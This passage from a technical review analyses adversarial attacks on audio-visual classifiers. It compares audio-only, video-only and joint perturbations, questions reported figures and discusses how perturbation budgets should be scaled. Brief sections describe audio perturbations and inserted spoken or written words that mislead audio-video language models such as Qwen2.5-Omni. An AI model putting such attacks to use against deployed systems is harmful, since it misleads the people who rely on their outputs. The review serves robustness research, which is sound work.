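In all twelve comparisons, the fused classifier with one clean stream is more accurate than the attacked single-stream model. A clean frame helps more than clean sound. Under MIM, a clean frame raises accuracy by 11 to 20 points over the attacked sound-only model, whereas clean sound adds 4 to 5 points over the attacked frame-only model. On AVE, accuracy under PGD falls between the results for the other two methods, at 20.15% under the audio-only attack, 11.44% under the video-only attack and 1.99% under the joint attack.

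The MIM result for the attacked frame-only model on MIT-MUSIC looks doubtful. It is 11.54%, the same as under FGSM, although on the other two datasets the model's accuracy under MIM is less than a third of its accuracy under FGSM. The match could be a coincidence, since 11.54% is only 12 of 104 videos, or the FGSM result may have ended up in the MIM table. If the true MIM figure is lower, the clean sound helped more than the table shows.

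When the attacker perturbs both streams, the fused classifier usually does worse than the attacked frame-only model, scoring lower in five of the six rows. The exception is FGSM on MIT-MUSIC, where it gets 16 videos right and the frame-only model gets 12. Tian and Xu take this as a sign that one corrupted stream can still help the other. But under MIM on the same dataset the fused classifier gets none right, so the benefit may only reflect the weakness of FGSM, a one-step attack.

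### Two figures for the same attack

Tian and Xu give the fused classifier's MIT-MUSIC accuracy under the video-only FGSM attack as 25.00% in their main results and as 45.19% in their comparisons of fusion designs and defences. The difference comes from the attack budget, which the captions give as 0.12 for single-stream attacks in the main results and 0.06 in the defence comparison. The paper gives no budget for the comparison of fusion designs, but the figures there for the concatenation classifier match those at 0.06.

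The other entries support this reading. The joint FGSM figure is 15.38% in all three places, as expected if the joint attacker always has 0.06 in each stream. The supplement's MIM results follow the same pattern. The video-only figure falls from 16.35% at 0.06 to 1.92% at 0.12, while the joint figure stays at 0.00%. On Kinetics-Sounds, the joint FGSM figure does change, from 8.18% to 8.09%, but only by three clips.

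FGSM also gains little from a larger audio budget. Doubling the audio budget reduces the number of correctly classified MIT-MUSIC videos only from 54 to 52, while doubling the video budget reduces it from 47 to 26. With MIM, doubling the audio budget reduces the number from 21 to 7. FGSM probably does worse because the gradient at the clean sound is a poor guide to the loss further away, so one large step partly overshoots. The 50% accuracy under the audio-only FGSM attack is therefore mostly due to the limits of FGSM, and is weak evidence that the clean frame protects the decision.

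### How the protection fades as the budget grows

Tian and Xu also vary the perturbation budget on all three datasets and plot the accuracy of the fused classifier and the clean single-stream model. At a budget of zero, the fused classifier is more accurate, with a lead of 6.7 points over the frame-only model on MIT-MUSIC. As the budget grows, it becomes less accurate than the model that ignores the attacked stream. Fusion is therefore still the better choice for a range of small perturbations.

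The budget at which fusion stops helping is uncertain by a factor of ten, because the axis label in the plots may be wrong. The plots label the budget in thousandths and run from 0 to 12, so the largest value would be 0.012. The tables use budgets of 0.06 and 0.12. If the unit should be hundredths, the plots would end at 0.12, the larger budget in the tables, which seems the more natural design.

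### Attacks on sound-source localisation

Tian and Xu then modify the classifier so that it also indicates where in the frame the sound comes from. The visual encoder keeps a grid of feature vectors $f_v^{\,i}$, one for each position $i$, instead of pooling them into one. The model compares each of them with the audio feature vector $f_a$ and computes a weighted average:

$$w_i=\frac{\exp(f_a\cdot f_v^{\,i})}{\sum_j\exp(f_a\cdot f_v^{\,j})},\qquad f_v^{\text{att}}=\sum_i w_i\,f_v^{\,i}$$

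The event classifier uses the averaged vector $f_v^{\text{att}}$ in place of the usual visual features. A position gets a large weight when its features match the sound, so the weights form a map of the likely source, even though training uses only event labels. On clean clips of someone playing the cello or shuffling cards, the map highlights the right region.

The attacker raises only the classification loss and doesn't target the map, but audio-only, video-only and joint attacks still shift the highlighted region away from the source. In one example, the model labels the perturbed clip "guitar" and highlights an area with no sound source. Tian and Xu describe the changes to the frames as almost imperceptible.

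The audio-only case is the most informative because every pixel is clean. The grid of visual features stays the same, but the perturbed $f_a$ changes the weights and therefore what the frame contributes to the class scores. This cannot happen in the plain concatenation classifier. Tian and Xu support the finding with example images from about ten kinds of event but give no localisation score, so it is unclear how often the map fails.

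### One attacked input against two clean ones

A classifier with only two streams has no majority to follow when they conflict. Karren Yang and colleagues therefore test models with three inputs, expecting that the two clean inputs might outweigh the attacked one. Their EPIC-Kitchens classifier receives video frames, optical flow (a map of how each part of the image moves between frames) and an audio spectrogram. It predicts one of 126 verbs and one of 331 nouns, and an action counts as correct only if both are right.

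They train two undefended versions. One concatenates the three feature vectors and passes them through a small nonlinear network. The other, mean fusion, trains a separate model for each input and adds up their raw scores. The attacker runs ten steps of PGD on one input at a time to raise the sum of the verb and noun losses. The L-infinity budget is 8/256 for frames and flow and 0.8 for the spectrogram.

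Each cell below gives verb, noun and action accuracy in percent. The last column is for a two-input model trained without the attacked input.

| Attacked input | Concatenation | Mean fusion | Attacked input left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0 / 42.1 / 30.2 | 56.8 / 40.4 / 27.6 | n/a |
| Frames | 0.1 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.3 / 0.8 / 0.0 | 55.8 / 31.4 / 21.9 |
| Optical flow | 0.2 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.3 / 0.3 / 0.0 | 50.0 / 37.2 / 23.8 |
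| Audio | 0.1 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.4 / 0.3 / 0.0 | 53.9 / 39.2 / 25.6 |

Attacking one input reduced action accuracy to 0.0% in all six cases, even though the other two inputs were clean. A model trained on only the two clean inputs would have scored between 21.9% and 25.6%.

Optical flow is normally computed from the frames, so an attacker who edits a video file would usually change both. The rows for frames and flow assume an attacker who somehow changes one and leaves the other clean. The audio row is an ordinary audio-only attack, and its result is the most striking because audio is the least useful input. Audio alone gives an action accuracy of 12.1%, compared with 18.7% for frames and 19.0% for flow. Leaving it out lowers the concatenation model's accuracy by only 4.6 points, but attacking it removes all 30.2 points. This fits the earlier derivation, in which a stream can overturn a lead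 that it did little to create.

Karren Yang and colleagues call mean fusion "soft voting", but the model adds raw scores, which have no upper limit. If it instead counted one vote per input, the right label would win whenever it scored highest on both clean inputs.

The clean inputs still affect the ranking below the top prediction. Under mean fusion, the correct verb is among the five highest-scoring verbs in 58.1% of clips when the attacker perturbs the frames, 64.2% for flow and 48.0% for audio, compared with 85.9% without an attack. The attack often raises a few wrong verbs above the correct one without erasing the evidence for it. Under concatenation, the correct verb is in the top five in only 21% to 25% of clips. The attacks reduce accuracy more for nouns than for verbs under both designs, and mean fusion keeps the correct noun in the top five in about one clip in six.

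Part of the problem lies in the fusion step, not only in the encoders. In another test, the attacker skips the encoder and directly perturbs the feature vector passed to the fusion step, with a budget of 3. Action accuracy again falls to 0.0% for both designs, though the budget is hard to interpret without knowing how large the features normally are. Targeted attacks, which aim for the verb and noun of a randomly chosen clip, leave an action accuracy of 2.0% to 2.6% for concatenation and 4.0% to 5.3% for mean fusion. Karren Yang and colleagues attribute most of this remaining accuracy to cases where the random target happens to match the true label.

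The number of classes may matter too. The same group attacked a model that uses video, audio and text to judge whether a film review is positive or negative. With concatenation, its accuracy fell from 79.8% to 56.9% under an audio attack and to 51.2% under a video attack, both slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. An attacker there can cause only one wrong answer, whereas on EPIC-Kitchens any of 125 wrong verbs will do. But the data and encoders also differ, so the number of classes is only one possible explanation.

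These experiments use one perturbation budget per input, and nearly every result on EPIC-Kitchens is close to zero, so they can't show which of the three inputs is the weakest. They also can't show how small a perturbation would have to be for the two clean inputs to withstand it.

More recent models are also vulnerable, at least for some kinds of question. In *SoundBreak*, a universal audio perturbation overturned 96% of an audio-video-language model's correct answers on AVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about videos. It overturned only 14% on Music-AVQA, which asks for short answers about musical performances. A perturbation computed on Music-AVQA itself overturned 89% there, so the low figure came largely from the change of dataset. The clean video offered little protection once the attackers had suitable clips.

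## Are audio-only attacks more effective than video-only attacks?

Whether an audio-only or a video-only attack does more damage varies between classifiers, even on datasets with the same name. Tian and Xu found the video-only attack stronger in every comparison they made. Yang and colleagues found the audio-only attack stronger, with a much larger gap between the two.

### Kinetics-Sounds with the audio as the weaker stream

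Yang and colleagues train a classifier on 31 classes of Kinetics-Sounds. It has one ResNet18 for each stream and a linear layer on top of the joined features. Its input is the sound and the first, middle and last frames of each ten-second clip. They attack one stream using L2 PGD with a budget of 1.0. For reference, they also remove each stream entirely and measure how well the same classifier does with the other.

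The table gives accuracy in percent. The first row is ordinary joint training. The other three methods aim to make a classifier learn more evenly from audio and video, and none of them is a defence against attacks.

| Training method | Clean | Audio attacked | Audio removed | Video attacked | Video removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 64.3 | 11.0 | 23.0 | 61.6 | 48.0 |
| Gradient Blending | 70.4 | 15.7 | 43.0 | 65.6 | 48.3 |
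| On-the-fly Gradient Modulation | 65.1 | 11.6 | 20.7 | 62.4 | 46.3 |
| Prototypical Modal Rebalance | 68.9 | 15.2 | 31.5 | 64.9 | 48.4 |

With joint training, the audio-only attack lowers accuracy by 53.3 points and the video-only attack by 2.7. The other three methods raise clean accuracy but leave a gap of about 50 points between the two attacks. The gap is that large even with Gradient Blending, where removing the audio lowers accuracy by only 5 points more than removing the video.

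Attacking the audio lowers the jointly trained classifier's accuracy more than removing the audio does. The classifier labels 23.0% of the clips correctly from the frames alone, but only 11.0% from the frames and perturbed sound together. So on at least 12 clips in every 100, the frames alone give the right label and adding the perturbed sound makes it wrong. The attack replaces the evidence in the audio with evidence for another class.

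Accuracy was 61.6% under the video-only attack and 48.0% with the video removed, so the perturbed frames still helped the classifier. An attacker with a large enough budget could make the frames no more useful than missing ones, and probably misleading. The budget of 1.0 was evidently too small for that, so the result doesn't show how much damage a video-only attack can do.

Yang and colleagues' results with FGM, the one-step L2 counterpart of FGSM, also fit this reading. On the video, FGM and PGD both reduced accuracy to 61.6%. Extra steps help when the gradient changes along the way, and it hardly changes within a very small budget. On the audio, PGD reduced accuracy to 11.0%, compared with 14.3% for FGM. However, a video encoder that responds only weakly to any perturbation could produce the same pattern, so we can't tell from these figures whether the video stream is robust or the budget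 was small.

Yang and colleagues then repeat the L2 PGD attack over a range of budgets, for joint training and for three training methods intended to make models robust. The audio-only attack is more effective for all four. They also plot the share of clips that withstand a perturbation of a given size in each stream of the jointly trained model, and again find the audio more vulnerable. The result therefore does not depend on one particular budget. But both streams always get the same budget, so if a budget of 1.0 disturbs the frames much less than the sound, so does every other budget they test.

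### A transformer on VGGSound

Audio attacks were also more effective against a different design on a larger dataset. Yang and colleagues trained their transformer, which mixes the two streams before the final layer, from scratch on VGGSound and tested it on 13,954 clips. L2 PGD reduced accuracy to 43.1% when applied to the video and to 22.8% when applied to the audio. FGM gave similar results, with 43.3% for video and 25.9% for audio.

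The difference of 20.3 points amounts to more than 2,800 test clips, so chance cannot explain it. It is smaller than on Kinetics-Sounds, but clean accuracy is also lower here. Yang and colleagues trained another version with part of their own method, and it had a clean accuracy of 47.1%. The video-only attack again had little effect, lowering accuracy by 4.3 points, while the audio-only attack lowered it by 23.4.

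Yang and colleagues use a budget of 0.5 for joint attacks and 1.0 for single-stream attacks. The joint attack leaves accuracy at 32.6% on VGGSound and 26.8% on Kinetics-Sounds, compared with 22.8% and 11.0% for the audio-only attack. Under equal budgets, this would mean that the attack algorithm had failed, because a joint attacker could always leave the frames untouched. With these budgets, it means that an attacker gains more against these two classifiers from doubling the audio budget than from adding the video.

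### A small gap on AudioSet

Li, Qu and colleagues attack a larger model on AudioSet and Kinetics-Sounds. Its audio branch processes Mel-scale frequency bands with convolution and self-attention, and its video branch processes frames with a convolutional network and a transformer. The model joins their features midway through the network. All the attacks use L2 PGD with a budget of 0.1 and 20 steps.

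In the table, AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen clip from a class scores higher for that class than a randomly chosen clip from outside it, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Attack | AudioSet mAP | AudioSet AUC | Kinetics-Sounds accuracy | Kinetics-Sounds mAP | Kinetics-Sounds AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.427 | 0.971 | 86.5% | 0.853 | 0.987 |
| Audio-only | 0.310 | 0.940 | 85.6% | 0.851 | 0.987 |
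| Video-only | 0.339 | 0.954 | 6.6% | 0.541 | 0.848 |
| Joint | 0.182 | 0.889 | 5.0% | 0.513 | 0.824 |

On AudioSet, the audio-only attack removes 27% of the clean mAP and the video-only attack 21%. The audio-only attack also lowers AUC more. Li, Qu and colleagues describe the two streams as about equally robust, which is fair given a difference of 0.029. They find this interesting because AudioSet's labels name sounds, so one might have expected the audio to matter much more.

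The joint attack lowers mAP by 0.245, more than the 0.205 total for the two single-stream attacks (0.117 and 0.088). This could happen if perturbing one stream uses up most of a clip's margin, so that perturbing the other only has to remove the little that remains.

Li, Qu and colleagues also include an audio-only model, which scores 0.383 on clean clips, a figure they credit to an earlier network called PANNs. The fused classifier scores 0.339 when an attacker perturbs only the frames, which is worse than the audio-only model's clean score. When the attacker perturbs only the audio, the clean frames offer some protection, as the fused classifier scores 0.310 and the audio-only model scores 0.183. This benefit disappears when the attacker perturbs both streams, and the fused classifier scores 0.182.

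### Kinetics-Sounds with the video as the weaker stream

On Kinetics-Sounds, the same algorithm with the same budget gave a very different result. The audio-only attack lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, or about 14 of the 1,504 validation clips. The video-only attack lowered it by 79.9 points, leaving about 99 clips correctly classified. Random guessing among the 34 classes would get about 44 right. Adding the audio perturbation to the video perturbation lowered accuracy by only another 1.6 points.

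This is the reverse of what Yang and colleagues found on a dataset of the same name.

| | Yang and colleagues | Li, Qu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 31 | 34 |
| L2 budget | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Clean accuracy | 64.3% | 86.5% |
| Under the audio-only attack | 11.0% | 85.6% |
| Under the video-only attack | 61.6% | 6.6% |

The clips differ somewhat, but a few extra classes are very unlikely to explain the difference in results. The clean accuracies are 22 points apart, so the two groups were attacking very different classifiers. Li, Qu and colleagues also set a video perturbation limit that was nominally a tenth as large, yet their attack did about thirty times as much damage. However, the same L2 figure may not represent the same disturbance in both papers.

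Li, Qu and colleagues conclude that audio attacks did not affect the classifier at all on this dataset. That is nearly right for this budget, but they do not report the classifier's accuracy with the audio removed. If removing the audio lowered accuracy by 10 points, an attack that lowers it by 0.9 would be too weak to test the audio stream, just as the video-only attack of Yang and colleagues was too weak to test the video stream. If removing the audio did not lower accuracy, the classifier would be making little use of it on clean clips, although perturbed audio could still mislead the classifier. Li, Qu and colleagues also left the audio-only model out of their Kinetics-Sounds experiments because its accuracy was low, so no comparison with a single-stream model is available.

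### Five percent accuracy with half the average precision

Under the joint attack, the classifier labels 5.0% of the Kinetics-Sounds clips correctly, but its mAP is 0.513, well above the value of about 0.03 that ranking the clips at random would give.

Accuracy can fall to zero while average precision stays well above zero, because average precision ignores how the classes rank within a clip. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of cello and violin clips, and the attack makes the classifier label every cello clip "violin" and every violin clip "cello", each time by a small margin. Accuracy on these clips is then zero. Other clips still score low for both instruments, so the cello and violin clips fill the top of a ranking by cello score. If they are evenly mixed, the average precision for cello is about 0.5, because about half the clips down to any point in that part of the ranking are cello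 clips. Even if every violin clip ranked above every cello clip, the average precision would be about 0.31.

The attack on Kinetics-Sounds may have pushed one wrong class just above the right one without erasing most of the evidence for the right one. Karren Yang and colleagues saw something similar on EPIC-Kitchens, where the correct verb often stayed among the top five. Accuracy is the measure that matters to someone who uses only the classifier's first answer, but mAP is the better guide for someone searching a collection for cello clips, and the damage by that measure is smaller.

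The mAP column may still contain an error. For a classifier trained with their defence, Li, Qu and colleagues report an mAP of 0.734 and an AUC of 0.623 under the joint attack. With 34 classes and one label per clip, mAP can exceed the average AUC by only about 0.03, because a high average precision requires most of a class's clips to rank near the top. At least one of the two figures must therefore be wrong, and they may have been swapped. The rows for the undefended classifier do not have this problem, and their order is the same by all three measures.

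### Active speaker detection

*Push-Pull* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compares audio-only and video-only attacks on a related task, active speaker detection, in which a model decides frame by frame whether the person in view is speaking. The detector has only two labels, but it combines sound and picture as an event classifier does. The model is TalkNet, which receives a sequence of cropped faces and the accompanying audio. The two streams exchange information through cross-attention before the model joins them.

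Chen and colleagues select 450 samples that TalkNet classifies correctly, half with speech and half without, so the mAP before the attack is 100%. They use PGD with an L-infinity budget of 0.0005 for the audio and 0.5 for the video. The audio-only attack lowers the mAP to 99%, the video-only attack to 77% and the joint attack to 65.2%. In their other settings, the audio-only attack is also the weakest and the joint attack the strongest.

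Chen and colleagues set the video budget numerically a thousand times higher than the audio budget because the changes that people fail to notice differ greatly in size between the two inputs. They checked the joint attack on five volunteers, who matched a reference clip to either the clean or the perturbed version. The volunteers were right in 32 of 60 judgements, close to chance. This suggests that both perturbations were hard to notice, but it doesn't show that they were equally hard. Perhaps the audio budget could have been several times larger before anyone heard a difference.

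The 99% figure understates the effect of the audio perturbation. Alone, it lowered performance by 1 point, but adding it to the video perturbation lowered performance by another 11.8 points. The joint attack therefore caused a larger drop than the sum of the drops from the two separate attacks, as it did on AudioSet. In a separate test on other samples, Chen and colleagues found that the joint attack changed TalkNet's audio features after cross-attention by 17% of their original length and its video features by 32%.

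The attacker's choice of loss slightly complicates the comparison. During training, TalkNet makes separate predictions from its audio and video features as well as a combined prediction, which is the only one used after training. By default, the attacker in these experiments tries to raise the loss on all three, so an audio-only attacker might use part of the budget on predictions that don't affect the detector's output. Still, the extra losses appear to help the search, since Chen and colleagues found that a joint attack was less damaging when it raised only the loss on the combined prediction.

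### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers have added little to the direct comparison of audio-only and video-only attacks on event classifiers. Zhang, Liang and colleagues, whose 2025 attacks are among the strongest on Kinetics-Sounds, perturb both streams. They test the streams separately only by hiding random parts of a clip, up to 30% of its length. Hiding video reduced accuracy more than hiding audio, by a margin of 12.3%. This test measures the harm from missing information, and the results of Yang and colleagues show that an attack can do much more or much less harm.

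*SoundBreak* has the opposite limitation because it perturbs only the audio. Without a video-only attack on the same model, its results can't show whether the audio was the weaker stream. The perturbation that overturned 96% of the correct answers on AVQA also had about four times the energy of the original sound (a signal-to-noise ratio of −6.23 decibels). A quieter one, at −1.77 decibels, overturned 89% but still had more energy than the original sound.

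Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, do attack one stream at a time. Their model takes video, audio and text, and judges either the sentiment of a speaker (the CMU-MOSEI dataset) or whether a remark is humorous (UR-FUNNY). They add the perturbations to the features that represent each input, not to the recordings themselves. The budget for stream $m$ is

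$$\epsilon_m=\lambda\,\|x_m\|_F$$

where $x_m$ is the table of features for that stream and the norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. With $\lambda=0.1$, for example, the attacker may change each stream's features by a tenth of their overall size. This puts the streams on a common relative scale, which an equal absolute budget does not.

For a small perturbation, the loss rises by roughly the perturbation's size multiplied by the size of the gradient. A single-stream attack therefore raises the loss by about

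$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_m\approx\lambda\,\|x_m\|_F\,\|\nabla_{x_m}\mathcal{L}\|_F$$

so a stream is vulnerable if its features are large, if the loss is sensitive to them, or both. In PGD attacks on CMU-MOSEI with $\lambda$ up to 0.5, the video was the most vulnerable of the three streams. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also tried giving more of the budget to whichever stream this estimate identified as most vulnerable. At $\lambda=0.2$ the undefended model's accuracy then fell to 21.7%, compared with 22.9% when all streams had equal shares. The gain is small, but the procedure shifts the budget only partly towards the weaker stream.

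Attacks that perturb features directly reveal more about the later layers of the model than about the recordings. An attacker who edits a file can change the features only through the encoder, and some perturbed features may not correspond to any recording that resembles the original. A stream could therefore look vulnerable in feature space but be hard to attack in practice.

*A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) tests gradient-free attacks on language models that accept sound and video. The attacker inserts misleading words into a clip, either as speech or as on-screen text. On questions about the picture, written words misled Qwen2.5-Omni-7B in 50.3% of cases and spoken words in 24.3%. Even on questions about the sound, written words were more effective, at 46.2% against 34.9%. The inserted words are easy to see or hear and aren't limited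 by a perturbation budget in the usual sense, so these results don't establish which stream is more vulnerable to small perturbations.

### What the comparisons have in common

Neither audio-only nor video-only attacks are more effective in general. The audio-only attack did more damage in both of Yang and colleagues' experiments and, by a small margin, on Li, Qu and colleagues' AudioSet classifier. The video-only attack did more damage on Li, Qu and colleagues' Kinetics-Sounds classifier, in active speaker detection and in all of Tian and Xu's tests. The more damaging attack differed between Li, Qu and colleagues' two datasets even though the attack algorithm, number of steps and nominal budget were the same.

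The largest gaps are hard to interpret because in each case one of the two attacks hardly worked. Yang and colleagues' video-only attack lowered performance by 2.7 points on Kinetics-Sounds, Li, Qu and colleagues' audio-only attack lowered it by 0.9, and Chen and colleagues' audio-only attack lowered it by 1. A stream that withstands one small perturbation may be robust, or the attacker may have needed a larger budget. The gaps were smaller where both attacks did serious damage, as on AudioSet and in Tian and Xu's experiments.

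The more effective attack clearly does severe damage, although it is much less clear which attack that is. Perturbing only the audio reduced one Kinetics-Sounds classifier's accuracy to 11.0%, and perturbing only the video frames reduced another's to 6.6%. An engineer who knows only that a classifier uses both streams therefore has no basis for protecting just one.

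## Is an equal budget for audio and video a fair comparison?

Giving audio and video the same budget ε is not a fair comparison, because how much change ε allows depends on the units of the input. If an engineer multiplied every waveform sample by ten and divided the first layer's weights by ten, the classifier would give the same answers. But the same ε would allow only a tenth as much change to the sound, so the audio stream would look more robust. A finding that one stream is weaker "at equal ε" therefore depends partly on preprocessing.

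### One number on three kinds of input

Waveform samples usually range from −1 to 1, and a moderately loud recording might have a root-mean-square (RMS) level of 0.1. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.06 can change every sample of that recording by up to 60% of its RMS level. The limit is the same in loud and quiet passages, so the perturbation may be the only audible sound in a pause between two notes.

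In a log-spectrogram, each entry is the logarithm of the sound's power in one frequency band during one short interval. Adding 0.06 to a natural logarithm multiplies the power by $e^{0.06}\approx1.06$, a change of about 0.26 decibels. The perturbation is therefore proportional to the sound and almost vanishes where the clip is silent.

Many image networks take normalised pixels. The engineer rescales the grey levels from 0–255 to 0–1, subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation of about 0.225. One normalised unit is then $0.225\times255\approx57$ grey levels, so a change of 0.06 is about 3.4 grey levels. Without the division by 0.225, it would be about 15.

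The table gives the budgets for single-stream attacks.

| Study | Audio input | Video input | Norm | Audio ε | Video ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and Xu | waveform, 66,150 samples | one frame | L-infinity | 0.06 or 0.12 | 0.06 or 0.12 |
| Karren Yang and colleagues | spectrogram | frames and optical flow | L-infinity | 0.8 | 8/256 |
| Yang and colleagues, Kinetics-Sounds | format not stated | three frames | L2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
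| Yang and colleagues, VGGSound | format not stated | one frame | L2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Li, Qu and colleagues | Mel-scale bands | frames | L2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chen and colleagues | soundtrack | cropped faces | L-infinity | 0.0005 | 0.5 |
| Zhang, Zhao and colleagues | features | features | Frobenius | λ × feature norm | λ × feature norm |

The main information missing from these reports is how the inputs were scaled. Tian and Xu do not state how they scale the waveform or the frame, and Yang and colleagues give neither the scaling nor the frame size. Karren Yang and colleagues take their preprocessing from an earlier action-recognition model. The conversions below therefore assume common conventions, and different ones would change the results.

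Karren Yang and colleagues use a budget of 0.8 for audio and 8/256 for frames. The audio budget is about 26 times the frame budget, but the ratio means little because the two are in different units. If pixels run from 0 to 1, 8/256 is about eight grey levels. If the spectrogram holds natural logarithms of power, 0.8 lets the attacker raise or lower each entry by 3.5 decibels. If it holds natural logarithms of amplitude, the limit is 7 decibels.

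### From an L2 budget to grey levels

An L2 budget also depends on how many values the input has. Doubling a frame's width and height by repeating each pixel doubles the L2 norm of the same visible change. A fixed L2 budget therefore allows less visible change in a larger frame.

ResNet18 usually takes a frame of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 150,528 values. If an attacker spreads an L2 budget of 1 evenly over them, each value changes by

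$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{150{,}528}}\approx0.0026$$

This is about 0.15 of one grey level for normalised pixels, or about 0.09 if it is spread over the three frames that Yang and colleagues use on Kinetics-Sounds.

Nobody could see such a change, and saving the frame as an ordinary image file would erase it, because rounding to whole grey levels would restore the original frame. An attacker who had to save the frame could instead use the same budget to move about 3,300 of the 150,528 values by one full level.

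A change this small can still reduce accuracy. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an L2 budget of 0.5 can lower an undefended ImageNet classifier's accuracy from about 76% to about 3%. A budget of 1 in normalised units is 0.225 on that scale. The budget for Yang and colleagues' video-only attack was therefore small but not unreasonably so, and the attack's weak effect may be due as much to the classifier's dependence on sound as to the budget.

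The figure from Li, Qu and colleagues is harder to make sense of. With normalised pixels, an L2 budget of 0.1 would allow changing only about 33 values in the entire clip by one grey level each. It would be surprising if such a small perturbation lowered a classifier's accuracy by 80 points, even when the attacker can use fractions of a grey level. Perhaps their pixels have other units, or 0.1 is not the norm of the whole video perturbation.

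### From an L-infinity budget to decibels

For sound, the natural yardstick is the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the level of the clip with the level of the perturbation. If every sample moves by exactly ε, the perturbation's RMS level is ε, and

$$\text{SNR}=20\log_{10}\frac{\text{RMS level of the clip}}{\epsilon}$$

FGSM changes almost every sample by ε, so the formula fits it well. PGD changes some samples by less than ε. If its changes were evenly distributed between −ε and ε, the ratio would be about 5 decibels higher than the formula gives.

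The table assumes a clip with an RMS level of 0.1. It includes budgets a tenth the size of those in Tian and Xu's tables because their plots label the budget in thousandths.

| ε | Waveform, signal-to-noise ratio | Normalised pixels, grey levels | Pixels from 0 to 1, grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 24 dB | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 0.012 | 18 dB | 0.7 | 3.1 |
| 0.06 | 4 dB | 3.4 | 15 |
| 0.12 | −1.6 dB | 6.9 | 31 |

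At a signal-to-noise ratio of 4 decibels, a listener would hear a hiss or rasp nearly as loud as the cello. At −1.6 decibels, the perturbation has more energy than the music, much like the quieter of the two *SoundBreak* perturbations. At 24 decibels, the hiss would be faint, but most people in a quiet room would probably still notice it. A cello has little energy in the upper frequencies of an 11,025 Hz recording, so it would not mask noise there, and the hiss would continue through every pause. For a quieter clip, the same budget gives a lower ratio. At an RMS level of 0.03, a budget of 0.06 gives −6 decibels.

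Tian and Xu aim to add perturbations that humans cannot perceive, and in their opening illustration they describe the changes to both streams as imperceptible. This is plausible for the video, because they inspected the attacked frames and saw no changes. That result fits a change of 3 to 7 grey levels better than one of 15 to 31, so their pixels were probably normalised. They report no listening test for the audio, and on the usual scale the changes would be audible at every budget in the table. They could be imperceptible on another scale. Some waveform networks take samples from −256 to 256, where a budget of 0.06 would leave the perturbation about 53 decibels below the clip.

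The spectrogram budget used by Karren Yang and colleagues is harder to judge by ear. Changing single entries by 3.5 decibels might sound like a warble on a sustained note and go unnoticed in a noisy kitchen. But there may be no recording whose spectrogram exactly matches the perturbed one, because neighbouring entries come from overlapping pieces of the same sound.

### Which results the units could explain

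If the usual scales apply, the conversion strengthens Tian and Xu's finding that the video-only attack did more damage, because the audio attacker had the larger relative budget. At ε = 0.06, the audio attacker can change the sound by 60% of its RMS level, while the video attacker can change the frame by about 6% of its typical contrast, or 27% if the pixels run from 0 to 1. Equal relative budgets would presumably widen the gap in damage. If the audio scale runs from −256 to 256, however, the audio budget is only 0.2% of the RMS level, and the comparison favours the video attacker.

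The units used by Yang and colleagues bias the comparison toward the result they reported. Their audio encoder is a ResNet18, a network designed for images, so the sound presumably enters as a spectrogram. If the spectrogram had 25,600 entries, like the one in Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), an evenly spread L2 budget would change each entry 4.2 times as much as each value in three video frames. With the single frame used for VGGSound, the factor would be 2.4.

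A twofold advantage in budget probably doesn't explain the difference. Yang and colleagues' joint attack on Kinetics-Sounds does far more damage with a budget of 0.5 than their video-only attack does with a budget of 1.0, and most of that damage probably comes from the attack on the audio. So the audio stream seems to be more vulnerable even with half the video's budget. Whether this holds with a quarter of the budget is unknown, but Yang and colleagues could find out by comparing the two streams at different budgets on their existing curves of accuracy against budget.

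### Other ways to set the budgets

One alternative is to make each budget a fixed fraction λ of the input's own norm. For a waveform, this fixes the signal-to-noise ratio. Setting λ = 0.1 gives 20 decibels whatever the recording's length or loudness, even if an engineer multiplies every sample by ten. But it doesn't control where the perturbation goes. An attacker limited to 20 decibels over a six-second clip could put all the energy into 0.06 seconds, where the noise would be as loud as the sound. The budget also depends on which pixel value counts as zero. Adding a constant to every pixel increases the frame's norm, which gives the attacker a larger budget without adding any detail to the picture.

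Perceptual measures account for what people notice. A loud sound hides a quieter one close to it in time and frequency, so the same noise energy can be obvious or inaudible. If an attacker raised half the entries of a log-power spectrogram by 0.8, lowered the rest by 0.8 and kept the phases, the signal-to-noise ratio would be about 8 decibels. But the error would fall at the same times and frequencies as the sound, so it might bother a listener less than a steady hiss at 24 decibels. Experimenters could test people instead of choosing a formula. They would raise the audio budget until volunteers picked out the perturbed clip in, say, 75% of trials, do the same for the video, and compare the attacks at those two budgets. Chen and colleagues tested volunteers on the joint attack but did not match the two streams in this way.

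A third approach is to search for the smallest perturbation that changes each clip's label, instead of fixing the budget. Yang and colleagues derive a lower bound on the size of this perturbation. To measure it, an experimenter would perturb only one stream, run an attack at increasing budgets and record the first budget that succeeds. The median over clips is the budget that changes the labels of half the clips. Li, Ma and colleagues similarly compare how large ε has to be, under several norms, for an attack on AudioSet models to work.

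This approach solves a problem with the largest gaps between audio-only and video-only results, where one of the two attacks barely worked. It gives an estimate of the minimum budget for each stream, even if one needs a budget a hundred times larger. The two estimates still have different units, so the experimenter has to convert them into decibels or detection rates before calling one stream weaker. They are also only upper bounds on the true minimum.

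### VARMAT: budgets relative to feature size

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, who set each stream's budget as a fraction of its feature norm, also built a training method called VARMAT, which they presented at the AAAI conference in 2026. Both their attack and their training method start from the same estimate of a stream's vulnerability, its feature norm times its gradient norm:

$$v_m=\|x_m\|_F\,\|\nabla_{x_m}\mathcal{L}\|_F$$

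This product takes only one forward and one backward pass to compute and, unlike an absolute budget, does not depend on the scale of the features.

Their vulnerability-aware attack uses these estimates to divide a budget. It first scales the $v_m$ to sum to one, giving $\bar v_m$, and then computes each stream's share:

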